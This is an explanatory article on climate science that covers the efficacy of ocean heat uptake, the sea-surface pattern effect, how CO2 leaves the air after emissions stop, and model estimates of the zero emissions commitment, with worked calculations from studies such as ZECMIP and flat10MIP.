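Once the fast response is over, the unrealised warming becomes εN/λ. *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part II* (2012), by Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues, reports an average efficacy of 1.29 in the same twelve models, with a range from 0.83 to 1.82. For an ECS of 3°C and an imbalance of 1 W/m², the average efficacy raises the unrealised warming from 0.8°C to about 1.0°C, and the range of efficacies gives 0.7 to 1.5°C. Two of the models had an efficacy below 1, so it is not certain that the correction raises the estimate. Most of the effect came through reflected sunlight, which suggests that low clouds are the most likely cause.

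It also follows that stopping the warming would require cutting the forcing by εN, which is more than N. Hansen, Sato and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a recent NASA model, in which the imbalance falls to half the initial forcing within five years of a CO2 doubling, while the surface temperature takes a century to get most of the way to equilibrium. They attribute the fast drop in the imbalance to almost immediate changes in clouds.

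### The pattern effect

Efficacy is a fixed number for each model and covers only the pattern that slow ocean warming produces. Winds, natural cycles and other influences also move warm and cool water. The pattern effect is the broader term for how climate feedbacks depend on where the sea surface warms. According to *Patterns of Surface Warming Matter for Climate Sensitivity*, an article in Eos, researchers assumed for decades that feedbacks depended mostly on the global average temperature.

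The tropical Pacific matters most. Air rises strongly from the very warm water in the west, so extra warming there heats the air high above the tropics, which radiates easily to space. The warming also favours bright low clouds over the cooler water farther east. Between 1981 and 2014, the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. This pattern helps the planet shed heat, and few scientists expect it to last until equilibrium.

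Zhou, Zelinka and colleagues (2021), in *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect*, estimated how much eventual warming this pattern might be masking. They used atmospheric model simulations with observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice since 1871 but with greenhouse gases and aerosols held at pre-industrial levels, so any change in the energy flowing to space came from the changing surface alone. In the late 2000s, the planet was losing 0.63 W/m² more than the same models' long-term feedbacks would give. The calculated energy imbalance was close to satellite measurements only when it included this extra loss.

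Their estimate of eventual warming takes only two steps. For 2005–2015 they used a forcing of 2.16 W/m², an imbalance of 0.71 W/m² and 0.77°C of warming. Ignoring the pattern effect gives:

λ = (2.16 − 0.71) / 0.77 = 1.88

Growth in forcing up to 2020 added 0.30 W/m², bringing the total to 2.46 W/m². Dividing this by a λ of 1.88 implies that the eventual warming above pre-industrial levels would be 1.3°C. Subtracting the extra 0.63 W/m² as well lowers λ to 1.06 and raises the eventual warming to 2.3°C. The 5–95% range is wide, from 1.3 to 10.3°C, because the calculation divides by λ, which is close to zero at one end of its range.

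The inputs are also dated, since the world has now warmed by more than 1.3°C. Repeating the calculation with 2025 values for forcing and warming, and the recent average imbalance, gives about 2.1°C without a pattern effect and 3.1°C if the effect is the same size as before. This update is rough because the pattern may have changed since.

Even if the larger figure is right, little of the difference would appear soon. In a variant with long-lived greenhouse gases held fixed and aerosols removed, Zhou and colleagues found that the pattern effect added 1.2°C to eventual warming but only 0.4°C by 2100.

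"Committed" in their title means that the forcing stays fixed. They calculated that people would have to lower CO2 by about 47 ppm to cancel the pattern effect, and subtracted the equivalent, 100 billion tonnes of carbon, from the carbon budget. That is about 370 billion tonnes of CO2, nearly three times the remaining budget for 1.5°C. But this deduction does not account for the carbon that the ocean and land would remove from the air after emissions stopped.

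The size of the effect depends heavily on which reconstruction of past sea temperatures is used. When Zhou and colleagues ran one of their models with the UK Met Office's reconstruction instead, its pattern effect fell from 0.59 to 0.33 W/m² and the eventual warming fell to 1.7°C. They preferred their first dataset because it tracked satellite measurements better, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.66. But against a longer satellite record, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.80.

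Lewis (2021), who has published some of the lower estimates of climate sensitivity, argued that the pattern effect varies too much between models and datasets to support the headline result. The effect does vary widely among the models that Zhou and colleagues used, from 0.23 to 1.30 W/m². Lewis also objected that they had measured it during the slow warming of the early 2000s, when it was unusually strong. They had partly tested this by extending one model to 2017, and the effect hardly changed, but the test used only the dataset that gives the larger value. The evidence that the recent pattern has hidden some eventual warming is fairly good, but the figure of a full degree is much less secure.

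Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, examined how the rate of warming relates to ECS. Climate models with a high ECS tend to warm faster than the world did after the 1970s, and several research groups had taken this as evidence that the true ECS is not high. Estimating ECS this way from the observed warming of 0.18°C per decade over 1981–2014 gives 2.7°C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9°C.

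Armour and colleagues compared two versions of each of eight models, one that simulated ocean temperatures and one whose atmosphere was given the observed temperatures. They then calculated the effective climate sensitivity, which is the ECS that would result if the feedbacks of 1981–2014 never changed. With the observed pattern of ocean temperatures, it averaged 2.1°C and was low even in models whose true ECS is high. Had the models reproduced that pattern, all eight would have warmed at close to the observed rate, and the link between warming rate and ECS would have largely disappeared. Recent warming is therefore weak evidence of whether the ECS is high. Evidence from ice ages and from studies of individual feedbacks still constrains the ECS to about 2 to 5°C.

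This removes an argument against high sensitivity but does not provide one for it. Armour and colleagues do not know why the models miss the observed pattern. The pattern could be an extreme natural swing, or a response to greenhouse gases, aerosols or Antarctic meltwater that the models get wrong. They also have not shown that models with an ECS above 4°C can produce the pattern on their own, which would be a fairer test than imposing it on them.

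Future warming depends partly on what caused the 1981–2014 pattern. If the pattern persists, the effective sensitivity stays near 2°C and this century's warming falls near the low end of the IPCC's projections. If the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean begin to warm faster, as models project and evidence from past climates supports, the same forcing will produce more warming. Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2024), in *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, likewise found that the eastern Pacific had slowed recent warming and that correcting for this raises projected warming.

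## How CO2 leaves the air after emissions stop

If people stopped emitting CO2, its concentration in the air would begin to fall. Chemical reactions in the air break down methane within a decade or so, but CO2 leaves the air only by moving into seawater, plants and soil, and eventually into rock. It moves into each at a very different speed.

### Where the carbon goes

If people released a large amount of CO2 all at once, much of what left the air in the first few years would go into surface water and plants. CO2 enters the ocean when its pressure is higher in the air than in the water, and the top layer of the ocean comes into balance with the air within about a year. On land, plants would add wood, leaves and roots faster than decay removed them.

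Once the surface water has come into balance with the CO2 in the air, the ocean can take up more only as fast as currents and mixing carry that water down and bring up older water. The older water can absorb more because it last touched the air when the air held less CO2. Deep water forms where cold, dense water sinks in the North Atlantic and around Antarctica. According to the review *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), this water stays away from the surface for centuries if it sinks in the North Atlantic and for millennia if it sinks near Antarctica.

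Even a fully mixed ocean would not absorb all the emitted CO2. Seawater holds a lot of carbon because CO2 reacts with dissolved carbonate to form bicarbonate, but this reaction uses up the carbonate. The Revelle factor measures how strongly the water resists further uptake. It is about 10 in much of today's surface water, so a 10% rise in atmospheric CO2 raises the total carbon in the water by only about 1%.

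The ocean holds about 64 times as much carbon as the pre-industrial air did. If new carbon were divided between them in that proportion, less than 2% would stay in the air. With a Revelle factor of 10, the ocean takes up only 6.4 times as much new carbon as the air, leaving roughly 14% in the air. The factor rises as the sea becomes warmer and more acidic, and at 15, roughly 19% stays in the air.

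Reactions with sediment and rock remove the rest. As CO2 makes the deep ocean more acidic, the water dissolves chalky sediment on the sea floor, which replaces some of the lost carbonate and lets the ocean absorb more CO2. In a slower process, rain containing CO2 weathers rocks on land, rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea, and marine life uses them to form new limestone, which stores the carbon. These reactions take from many thousands to about a hundred thousand years.

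### The impulse-response function

Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, followed such a release in fifteen models, ranging from simple box models to full Earth system models. They added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to an atmosphere that otherwise stayed at 389 ppm, its level in 2010. This is about eight and a half years of emissions at the 2025 rate, and it raises the concentration by 47 ppm. They then fitted a formula to the average of the models:

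IRF(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763e^(−t/4.304)

IRF stands for impulse-response function, and it gives the share of the release still in the air after t years. About 28% of the carbon leaves on a timescale of 4 years, another 28% on one of 37 years, and 22% on one of 394 years. The remaining 22% does not decay at all. With the terms in the same order as in the formula, the shares left are:

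IRF(20) = 0.217 + 0.213 + 0.163 + 0.003 = 0.60

IRF(100) = 0.217 + 0.174 + 0.018 + 0.000 = 0.41

IRF(1000) = 0.217 + 0.018 + 0.000 + 0.000 = 0.24

The models differ by roughly 14 percentage points either way at 20 years, 13 at 100 years and 9 at 1,000 years.

The 22% is permanent only within the formula, which covers the first thousand years. The formula's terms also do not correspond exactly to physical reservoirs. Sanderson and colleagues, who use a formula of the same form, loosely link the fastest term to surface water and quick-growing plants, the middle one to slower land uptake and intermediate ocean depths, and the slowest to the deep ocean.

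The models also show where the carbon goes. The averages do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Years after release | Air | Ocean | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 19% |
| 100 | 41% | 33% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 59% | 16% |

Land takes up about as much CO2 as the ocean for the first two decades, then takes up little more and later releases some of it. Land uptake is also less certain, with an uncertainty of ±20 percentage points at 100 years, compared with ±12 for the ocean. Researchers understand seawater chemistry well and can check ocean mixing by tracing CFCs and radiocarbon from nuclear tests as they spread downward, but they have no comparable check on how forests and soils will respond over a century.

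### Why the sinks outlast emissions

The ocean and land absorb CO2 in response to the amount in the air, whether or not people are still adding to it. In 2025, the air held 148 ppm more CO2 than in 1750. Just after emissions stopped, that excess would still be there, and most of the deep ocean would still hold much less carbon than it would at equilibrium with that air. The ocean and land would therefore keep absorbing carbon at first at close to their previous rate, which was about 6.8 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025.

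Today's excess CO2 is roughly the sum of what remains from each past year's emissions. By the formula, about 60% of the CO2 that people emitted in 2006 is still in the air, and about 41% of what they emitted in 1926. When emissions stop, each year's CO2 keeps declining along the same curve, and no new emissions replace what leaves the air.

Uptake slows as the transfer of carbon brings air, land and ocean closer to balance. In the experiment, 6.5% of the released CO2 leaves the air in the first year. The rate falls to about 0.6% of the original release a year after 20 years, and to 0.1% a year after a century. On land, faster plant growth produces more dead wood and litter, so decay increases until it matches growth. Falling CO2 also weakens the boost it gives to plant growth, so land can begin to release carbon.

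The share of a release that stays in the air depends on how much carbon people emit before and after it. Joos and colleagues repeated the experiment with pre-industrial air in ten of the models. On average over the first century, 34 to 47% of the release was in the air, compared with 45 to 62% when they started from 389 ppm. With a release fifty times as large, 5,000 billion tonnes, the pre-industrial share roughly doubled. They also ran one model with a very-high-emissions scenario, in which CO2 reaches 936 ppm by 2100 and almost 2,000 ppm by 3000. More than 80% of the added carbon was still in the air after a thousand years. A tonne emitted today will therefore stay in the air longer if people go on emitting a great deal, which is one reason not to treat 22% as a constant.

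### The remainder and the warming it sustains

Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, modelled CO2 levels up to the year 3000. In their model, emissions grew by 2% a year until CO2 reached a peak of between 450 and 1,200 ppm, and then stopped. By 3000, about 40% of the peak rise in CO2 above its pre-industrial level typically remained.

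That 40% follows from two simpler numbers. About half of all emissions are in the air at the peak, and ocean chemistry leaves about 20% of them there after a thousand years:

0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

A peak of 800 ppm would fall to about 500 ppm. By the same rule, the 2025 level of 425.6 ppm would fall to about 337 ppm, still 59 ppm above the 1750 level.

After emissions stop, the warming declines even less than the CO2 concentration. In all of the test cases, global temperature stayed within about 0.5°C of a constant level until the year 3000, because the ocean drew less heat from the surface as the forcing fell. By the forcing formula, CO2 forcing is 2.28 W/m² at 425.6 ppm and 1.03 W/m² at 337 ppm, so the lower concentration sustains about 45% of the eventual warming that the higher one would cause. When emissions ended in the model, only 50 to 60% of the eventual warming for the peak concentration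 had appeared, so the surface could cool only a little as CO2 fell.

The temperature result came from a single model, though other simplified models behaved similarly. Joos and colleagues' wider set of models also supports it. Between 20 and 1,000 years after a simulated release of CO2, the share still in the air fell from 60% to 25%, but the warming from the release fell only from 0.20 to 0.14°C.

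Lasting warming also means lasting changes in rainfall. Solomon and colleagues used 22 climate models to estimate that a CO2 peak of 450 ppm would reduce dry-season rain by about 8 to 10% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. Rainfall fell by about 10% during the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, but that decline ended after a decade or two.

Solomon and colleagues used "irreversible" to mean that a change would last beyond the year 3000 if nobody removed CO2 from the air or cooled the planet artificially. Both are possible in principle, but so far methods other than planting trees have removed very little CO2. Friedlingstein (2026), summarising the latest carbon budget, put their total at 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025, less than half an hour of fossil emissions.

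### What could weaken the sinks

Warming weakens both the ocean and land sinks. Warmer water holds less CO2, and a warmer surface layer is more buoyant, so it mixes less with the water below. Warmth also speeds up decay in soil. Sanderson and colleagues model these effects by reducing uptake by 1 to 6% for each degree of warming.

Joos and colleagues tested how much warming weakens the carbon sinks by holding the climate fixed in one model while CO2 rose. This lowered the average amount left in the air over the first thousand years by 8% for a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon into pre-industrial air, and by 40% for 5,000 billion tonnes. Warming therefore weakens the sinks modestly after small emissions and seriously after very large ones. But in some versions of their models, land lost carbon overall even after the small release, because soils lost more carbon through warming than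 plants gained from the extra CO2.

Plants also need nitrogen and phosphorus. Extra CO2 lets a tree make more sugar, but the tree cannot turn it all into wood and leaves without more of these nutrients. As forests grow, they lock up nitrogen in wood and litter, which leaves less for new growth. Phosphorus is often scarcest in the old, heavily weathered soils of the tropics. Warming partly offsets these shortages by speeding up decay, which releases nutrients as well as CO2.

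Models that leave out nutrients are likely to overestimate how much carbon plants will absorb. One of the fifteen models, TOTEM, links carbon to nitrogen and phosphorus. In TOTEM, an average of 67% of the released CO2 stayed in the air over the first century, the highest of the fifteen, whose average was 52%. But TOTEM differs from the others in many ways, so this is at best weak evidence about the effect of nutrients.

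Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, contains more carbon than the atmosphere, in plant remains that have been too cold to rot. When the ground thaws, microbes break these down and release CO2, or methane where the soil is waterlogged. Heat moves down through the ground slowly and old plant matter decays slowly, so the releases would continue after the surface stopped warming. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as CO2 by 2100 for each degree of warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. The central figure equals about a year and a half of current emissions. Releases of that size would offset only part of what the sinks absorb this century, but many Earth system models leave them out.

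Fire can release in hours carbon that a forest took decades to store. The loss is temporary if the forest grows back, but not if fires return before it can recover or if they burn peat, which takes thousands of years to build up. Muser Press' *Human activities and drought turn Amazon rainforest into a carbon source* (2026) reports that the Amazon now releases more CO2 than it absorbs, and attributes this to wildfires and deforestation.

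The Global Carbon Budget counts peat fires as human emissions because people light nearly all of them. Ending CO2 emissions would therefore mean stopping most of these fires, though drought would still make the remaining forests easier to burn.

### The land sink from 2024 to 2026

Land uptake of CO2 can vary widely. An El Niño can turn tropical forests from a carbon sink into a source, and the tropics accounted for much of the drop in land uptake in 2023–24 (Bennett, 2026, *Tropical forests stop absorbing carbon dioxide during El Niño events*).

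The land sink's recovery in 2025 was widespread, which is evidence against a permanent collapse. The Global Carbon Project's release describes land uptake as back at "former levels", while Carbon Brief and Friedlingstein call it a record. The difference matters little, because the 2025 estimate has an uncertainty of ±0.9 billion tonnes of carbon.

The longer trend is less reassuring, because Friedlingstein describes the land sink as roughly flat since 2000, although the rise in CO2 since then should have strengthened it. *New Study Shows Ocean Taking Up Growing Share of Carbon Emissions* (Fimbres Wood, 2026) describes research led by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography that also found no growth in net land uptake since 1990. The Scripps-led team found that ocean uptake had increased since 1990, while Friedlingstein sees little growth since 2016. Both could be right, since the periods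 differ, but *Global Carbon Budget 2026* also acknowledges that different methods give different estimates of the ocean sink's size and trend.

Friedlingstein estimates that climate change and natural variability made the land sink 19% smaller and the ocean sink 8% smaller over 2016–2025 than they would otherwise have been. Together, these reductions left about 3 billion tonnes more CO2 in the air each year, or 0.4 ppm. In the previous edition, the estimated reduction for land was 25%. At least part of the difference may come from the choice of years, because the new decade leaves out 2015, when an El Niño was developing, and includes 2025, when the land sink was strong.

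Another strong El Niño developed in 2026, and accounts of its effect so far conflict. In November, Friedlingstein saw no effect yet on the global land sink and expected the sink to be as large in 2026 as in 2025. A month later, SEJ's *El Niño Is Weakening a Key Natural Defense Against Warming* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that drought, heat and wildfires had already sharply reduced uptake by forests and soil. Either way, the weaker uptake that scientists expect in 2027 would not by itself indicate lasting damage. It would be more worrying if land uptake did not recover after this El Niño the way it recovered in 2025.

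## Why warming nearly stops when CO2 emissions stop

After CO2 emissions stop, the ocean gradually takes up less heat, which lets the surface warm, while carbon sinks slowly remove CO2 from the air, which lets the surface cool. Matthews and Caldeira (2008), in *Stabilizing climate requires near-zero emissions*, calculated the result of stopping CO2 emissions alone. Hare and Meinshausen had modeled stopping all emissions at once, so their result also included the effects of losing aerosols and methane.

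Matthews and Caldeira used a model of intermediate complexity, a simplified Earth system model that can simulate many centuries with modest computing power. In the model, a single release of CO2 warmed the surface, and the warming then barely changed for several centuries. They also calculated how much CO2 people could emit while keeping the temperature at a chosen level. The amount was close to zero, far less than people could emit while holding the CO2 concentration steady. In *Net Zero*, Allen, Friedlingstein and colleagues (2022) describe how the goal of net zero CO2 emissions grew out of the earlier focus on stabilising concentrations.

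Other groups soon got similar results, and in 2018 the IPCC set the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) to zero when it calculated the carbon budget for 1.5°C. The evidence was still thin, coming from a fairly small number of models and a mixture of experiments. In one comparison, some modellers had prescribed slightly negative emissions instead of zero, which biased the results towards cooling. The ZEC was the only one of the budget's five terms whose uncertainty the IPCC had not formally assessed.

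### Eighteen models and one experiment

*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) reported the first attempt to fix this, the Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project (ZECMIP). The project compared eighteen models, nine of them full Earth system models and nine of intermediate complexity.

In the main experiment, CO2 starts at about 285 ppm and rises by 1% a year. The modellers prescribe this rise and then work out the emissions it implies. When a model's total emissions reach 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (about 3,670 billion tonnes of CO2), the modellers immediately cut emissions to zero, and from then on the model calculates the CO2 level itself. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, these emissions cause about 1.65°C of warming. Land use, aerosols and all other gases stay at pre-industrial levels throughout.

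ZEC50 is the average temperature from year 40 to year 59 after emissions stop, minus the temperature when they stop. The temperature when they stop must also be averaged, over about 20 years, to smooth out natural swings. But the temperature stops climbing halfway through that window, so the 20-year average comes out too low and the ZEC too high. MacDougall and colleagues avoided this by taking the 20-year average from a parallel run in which CO2 kept rising.

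CO2 fell in every model. After 50 years it had dropped by between 52 and 91 ppm, with a mean of 76 ppm. The temperature did much less:

| Carbon emitted before the stop | Mean ZEC50 | Median | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion tonnes | −0.03°C | −0.06°C | −0.31 to 0.30°C | 0.15°C |
| 1,000 billion tonnes | −0.07°C | −0.05°C | −0.36 to 0.29°C | 0.19°C |
| 2,000 billion tonnes | 0.10°C | 0.10°C | −0.40 to 0.52°C | 0.26°C |

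The rows are not strictly comparable, because only 12 of the models ran more than one of these experiments. All the full models that did so had a higher ZEC50 after larger emissions, but some of the simpler models had a lower one. The *Corrigendum to “Is there warming in the pipeline?”* (2020), published two weeks after the paper, corrects only details of the funding.

The models' mean temperature change after emissions stop is near zero, but individual models behave quite differently. The UK's model keeps warming, a German one stays almost flat, and several others cool. *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Williams, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each of the nine full models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the UK model has added 11% to its earlier warming, while a Norwegian one has lost 22%.

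### The energy equation

To find out why the models differ, MacDougall and colleagues split the temperature change into three parts:

λT_ZEC = −F_ocean − F_land − ε(N − N_ze)

T_ZEC is the change in temperature since emissions stopped. Multiplying it by λ gives the resulting change in the heat the planet loses to space.

F_ocean is the forcing lost because the ocean has absorbed CO2 since emissions stopped, and F_land is the same for plants and soils. To calculate F_ocean, divide each year's ocean uptake by the total carbon then in the air, multiply by 5.35 W/m² (the constant in the forcing formula), and add up the years. If the air holds 1,147 billion tonnes of carbon, which is 540 ppm of CO2, and the ocean absorbs 3 billion tonnes in a year, the forcing falls by 5.35 × 3 / 1,147, or 0.014 W/m². Both terms have a minus sign because absorbing carbon cools the surface. If the land releases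 carbon, F_land is negative, so subtracting it adds warming.

N is the planet's heat uptake, nearly all of it by the ocean, and N_ze is its value when emissions reached zero. As the deep ocean warms, N drops below N_ze. This makes the bracket negative, so with the minus sign in front, the term is a warming. ε is the efficacy of ocean heat uptake. It is usually above 1, which increases this warming.

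The nine full models show how the balance works out in practice. These are averages from Williams and colleagues, in W/m²:

| | Around the stop | About 70 to 90 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing from CO2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Heat uptake | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Extra heat shed to space | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The forcing falls by nearly a quarter, but the ocean also takes up 0.6 W/m² less heat. The heat left for the planet to radiate to space stays almost the same, so the surface temperature must too.

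The same thing can be done by hand for the 76 ppm drop. A 1% rise from 285 ppm reaches about 540 ppm after 65 years, which is roughly when these models stopped emitting. A fall from 540 to 464 ppm lowers the forcing by:

5.35 × ln(540/464) = 0.81 W/m²

The starting level matters a little. From 500 ppm the drop would be 0.88 W/m², and from 600 ppm 0.72.

For the temperature to stay put, the effective decline in heat uptake must also be 0.81 W/m². With an efficacy of 1.29, the average that Geoffroy and colleagues found, heat uptake itself has to decline by 0.81 / 1.29, or 0.63 W/m². The decline in the table is 0.6. With λ at 1.2 W/m² per °C, the temperature change is:

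(1.29 × 0.6 − 0.81) / 1.2 = −0.03°C

This check is rough, because the CO2 figure is for 50 years and the heat figure is for somewhat later, but it shows how much the result depends on the efficacy. The same sum gives −0.17°C with an efficacy of 1, and −0.26 to +0.23°C across the full range in their models, 0.83 to 1.82. Varying this one poorly known number therefore covers most of the spread in ZECMIP. The exact limits mean little, because changing the efficacy in a real model would also change the other terms. MacDougall and colleagues put an uncertainty of ±30% on the efficacy and only ±10% on the forcing.

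### Why the land matters

Over the first decades after CO2 emissions stop, carbon uptake by both land and ocean is needed to keep the ZEC near zero. In every model that MacDougall and colleagues could analyse, the cooling from ocean carbon uptake was smaller than the warming from declining ocean heat uptake, so land carbon uptake had to make up the difference. Before ZECMIP, the usual explanation involved only the ocean. Sinking water carries both heat and carbon down, so the warming as the ocean takes up less heat was thought to be cancelled by the cooling as it continues to draw down CO2.

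Figures from Williams and colleagues give an idea of the size. Over the 50 years after the stop, the ocean's share of all the emitted carbon rises from 22% to 28%, and the land's from 26% to 34%. The ocean therefore accounts for 6 of the 14 percentage points that leave the air, or about 0.35 of the 0.81 W/m² in the worked example. If the land had absorbed nothing after the stop, the sum would give:

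(1.29 × 0.6 − 0.35) / 1.2 = +0.35°C

That overstates the effect, because the ocean would absorb somewhat more if the land absorbed less. Even so, a fair part of the reason warming nearly stops is that forests and soils keep storing carbon for decades after emissions stop, and scientists understand this part of the carbon cycle least well. MacDougall and colleagues call this dependence on land carbon uptake "concerning" for the robustness of ZEC50.

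A shortage of nutrients such as nitrogen could limit how much carbon plants take up. Eight of the eighteen models include a nitrogen cycle, and before emissions stop, land takes up less carbon in these models than in the other ten. After emissions stop, the difference nearly disappears, with a median uptake of 68 billion tonnes of carbon in the models with nitrogen and 63 billion in those without. Results also vary much less among the models with nitrogen.

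Williams and colleagues still expect nitrogen limits to raise the ZEC, because the three full models without them have the largest land sinks. Sanderson and colleagues, in their 2026 decomposition of the ZEC, found models with nitrogen cycles among both the warming and the cooling ones, and concluded that nitrogen does not determine whether the ZEC is positive or negative. The two views are compatible, because nitrogen limits can raise the ZEC in every model without being large enough to determine its sign.

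### A more realistic emissions path

In ZECMIP's main experiment, emissions are unrealistically high just before they stop, because a steady 1% annual rise in CO2 requires emissions to keep growing. At 540 ppm, the air gains 5.4 ppm a year, or 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon. If about half of emissions stay in the air, people would be emitting about 23 billion tonnes of carbon a year at that point, twice as much as in 2025.

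Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, used a simpler path, with emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for 100 years, close to the present rate, and then zero. The total is the same 1,000 billion tonnes, but every model now follows the same emissions, so differences in the results come from the models. The experiment included ten models: eight recent Earth system models, an older one and one of intermediate complexity.

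The ZEC50 in the Earth system models, whether a warming or a cooling, was on average about 30% smaller than in the 1% experiment. This is expected because, with slower emissions, more of the CO2 is old by the time emissions stop. The ocean and the sinks have had longer to respond to it, so less adjustment remains.

When emissions decline gradually, even more of the adjustment happens before they reach zero. Nine ZECMIP models also ran an experiment in which emissions followed a bell-shaped curve over a century, again totalling 1,000 billion tonnes. When emissions reached zero, the temperature was very close to that in the abrupt experiment at the same date, but it generally changed less after that point than in the abrupt experiment. Koven and colleagues (2023) also showed that much of the ZEC appears before emissions reach zero if they fall gradually. They argue that the ZEC should be treated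 as a departure from the straight-line relation between warming and total emissions, at whatever point on the emissions path it occurs.

Nobody expects emissions to stop overnight, so ZEC values need to be interpreted with a gradual phase-out in mind. In a model with a ZEC50 of +0.2°C, much of that warming would occur during a 50-year phase-out, and the temperature would seem to level off close to net zero. The final temperature would be no lower. Warming may therefore peak slightly before or after net zero, and both happened in flat10MIP simulations in which emissions fell smoothly through zero and became negative.

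### Heat against carbon

The energy equation gives results in watts. To get an answer in degrees, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple model to each of the ten models in flat10MIP. The simple model combines the two-box ocean with a carbon formula like the one Joos and colleagues used, with sinks that weaken as the planet warms. They used it to calculate how much the surface would warm if CO2 stayed at its level on the day emissions stopped, and how much it would cool because CO2 declines.

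| Change since emissions stopped | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from heat | +0.22°C | +0.34°C |
| Cooling from carbon | −0.23°C | −0.36°C |
| Total | −0.01°C | −0.02°C |

The heat row shows the constant-concentration commitment over its first 50 and 100 years. The carbon row shows the effect of carbon sinks, which the older experiments left out. The delayed warming that Wigley and others calculated is therefore real and present in these models, but the sinks offset it about as fast as it occurs.

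The split also helps to explain why arguments about climate sensitivity change the ZEC less than one might expect. Sanderson and colleagues approximate the heat part as:

T0 × (1/r − 1) × t/τ

T0 is the warming when emissions stop, r is the realised warming fraction, t is the number of years since emissions stopped and τ is the slow timescale of the ocean. The unrealised warming is T0 × (1/r − 1), and t/τ is the share of it that has arrived. The estimate uses 1.7°C for T0, 0.6 for r and 440 years for τ, which gives an unrealised warming of 1.13°C. If r is actually 0.5, the unrealised warming rises by 0.57°C to 1.70°C. Only 50/440 of this increase, about 11%, arrives within 50 years, so ZEC50 rises by just 0.06°C.

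Sanderson and colleagues give rounder figures of 0.5°C and 0.05°C because they use the slope of the formula at 0.6. In their abstract they call the change a "10 per cent" reduction, but they calculate it by subtracting 0.1 from the fraction, which is ten percentage points.

They call this a buffering effect of the carbon cycle, which is a bit misleading because the carbon term in their formula does not depend on r. That term cancels most of the heat term on average, but the tenfold reduction from 0.57 to 0.06°C comes entirely from the slowness of the ocean and would be the same if CO2 stayed constant. The reduction is therefore temporary, and after 100 years the same change in r adds twice as much to the ZEC.

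Sensitivity still affects the ZEC. Two modelling groups ran ZECMIP with ECS set to different values in the same model. As ECS rose from 2°C to 5°C, ZEC50 rose from 0.01 to 0.18°C in the Bern model and from −0.15 to 0.22°C in the University of Victoria's model. Sanderson and colleagues also found that ECS was the parameter most closely linked to the ZEC in their fits, with a correlation of about 0.55. MacDougall and colleagues found virtually no correlation between ECS and ZEC50 across their models (0.04), but comparing different models is a less controlled test because they differ in many ways at once. ZEC50 is also a small difference between two large effects, and such a difference seldom follows any single cause closely.

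### Whether heat and carbon have to cancel

Some cancellation follows directly from the physics, because the heat effect causes warming and the carbon effect causes cooling in all ten flat10MIP models. There is no equally simple reason for the two effects to be the same size.

One good reason to suspect a deeper link is that the same currents and mixing carry both heat and carbon into the ocean's interior. In a model with slower mixing, the remaining warming should therefore arrive more slowly, and the ocean should also absorb CO2 more slowly. In most models, the total heat and total carbon that the ocean has absorbed rise together while emissions continue.

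After emissions stop, the link is hard to find. If models with a strong heat effect also had a strong carbon effect, errors in the two would largely cancel and the totals would cluster tightly. Sanderson and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.137°C for the heat part and 0.062°C for the carbon part. With a perfect link, the total would vary by only about 0.075°C. With no link at all, it would vary by:

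√(0.137² + 0.062²) = 0.150°C

The actual figure is 0.145°C, and the correlation between the two parts is close to zero.

They call the match "unlikely to be mere coincidence" in one passage and "a quantitative coincidence" in another. CICERO, the Norwegian climate institute where several of them work, says on its website that the effects roughly cancel "by chance". The simple model they fitted treats heat and carbon as nearly independent, so it may well miss a connection that exists in the full models. But the land supplies a large part of the carbon effect, and ocean currents have little influence on how fast forests grow. The average ZEC50 also rose from slightly negative to slightly positive when ZECMIP's emissions doubled to 2,000 billion tonnes, which would not happen if the effects had to cancel, although the two experiments used somewhat different sets of models.

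The near-zero figure seems more likely to be mostly a coincidence, at least for the first century. If so, it applies to this planet at roughly this level of warming, and there is less reason to trust it outside the conditions that modellers have tested.

### How far to trust a mean near zero

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC relied heavily on ZECMIP. It kept zero as its central estimate of the ZEC for carbon budgets, with low confidence in the sign, and judged that the ZEC was likely to be smaller than 0.3°C in either direction over about half a century. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three, so the chance of a value outside that range could be as high as one in three.

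That caution looks right. The spread of 0.19°C across the eighteen models is a better guide to how far the real value could lie from zero than the standard error of their average. If the models were independent, that error would be 0.19 / √18, or about 0.04°C, and a mean of −0.07°C would lean towards cooling. But many models share code and assumptions, and even with independent models, the real climate could differ from their average.

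Natural variability also makes the ZEC hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues, citing Borowiak and colleagues (2024), note that the ZEC is small relative to this variability and that they had only one run of each model. A French model had a ZEC50 of +0.05°C in ZECMIP and −0.19°C in the fit to its flat10MIP run. Its developers had updated it in between and the emissions path was different, so natural variability is not the only possible cause. Still, the sign of the ZEC in a single run deserves little weight. Several runs of each model would help, and flat10MIP's designers recommend at least three for the next round.

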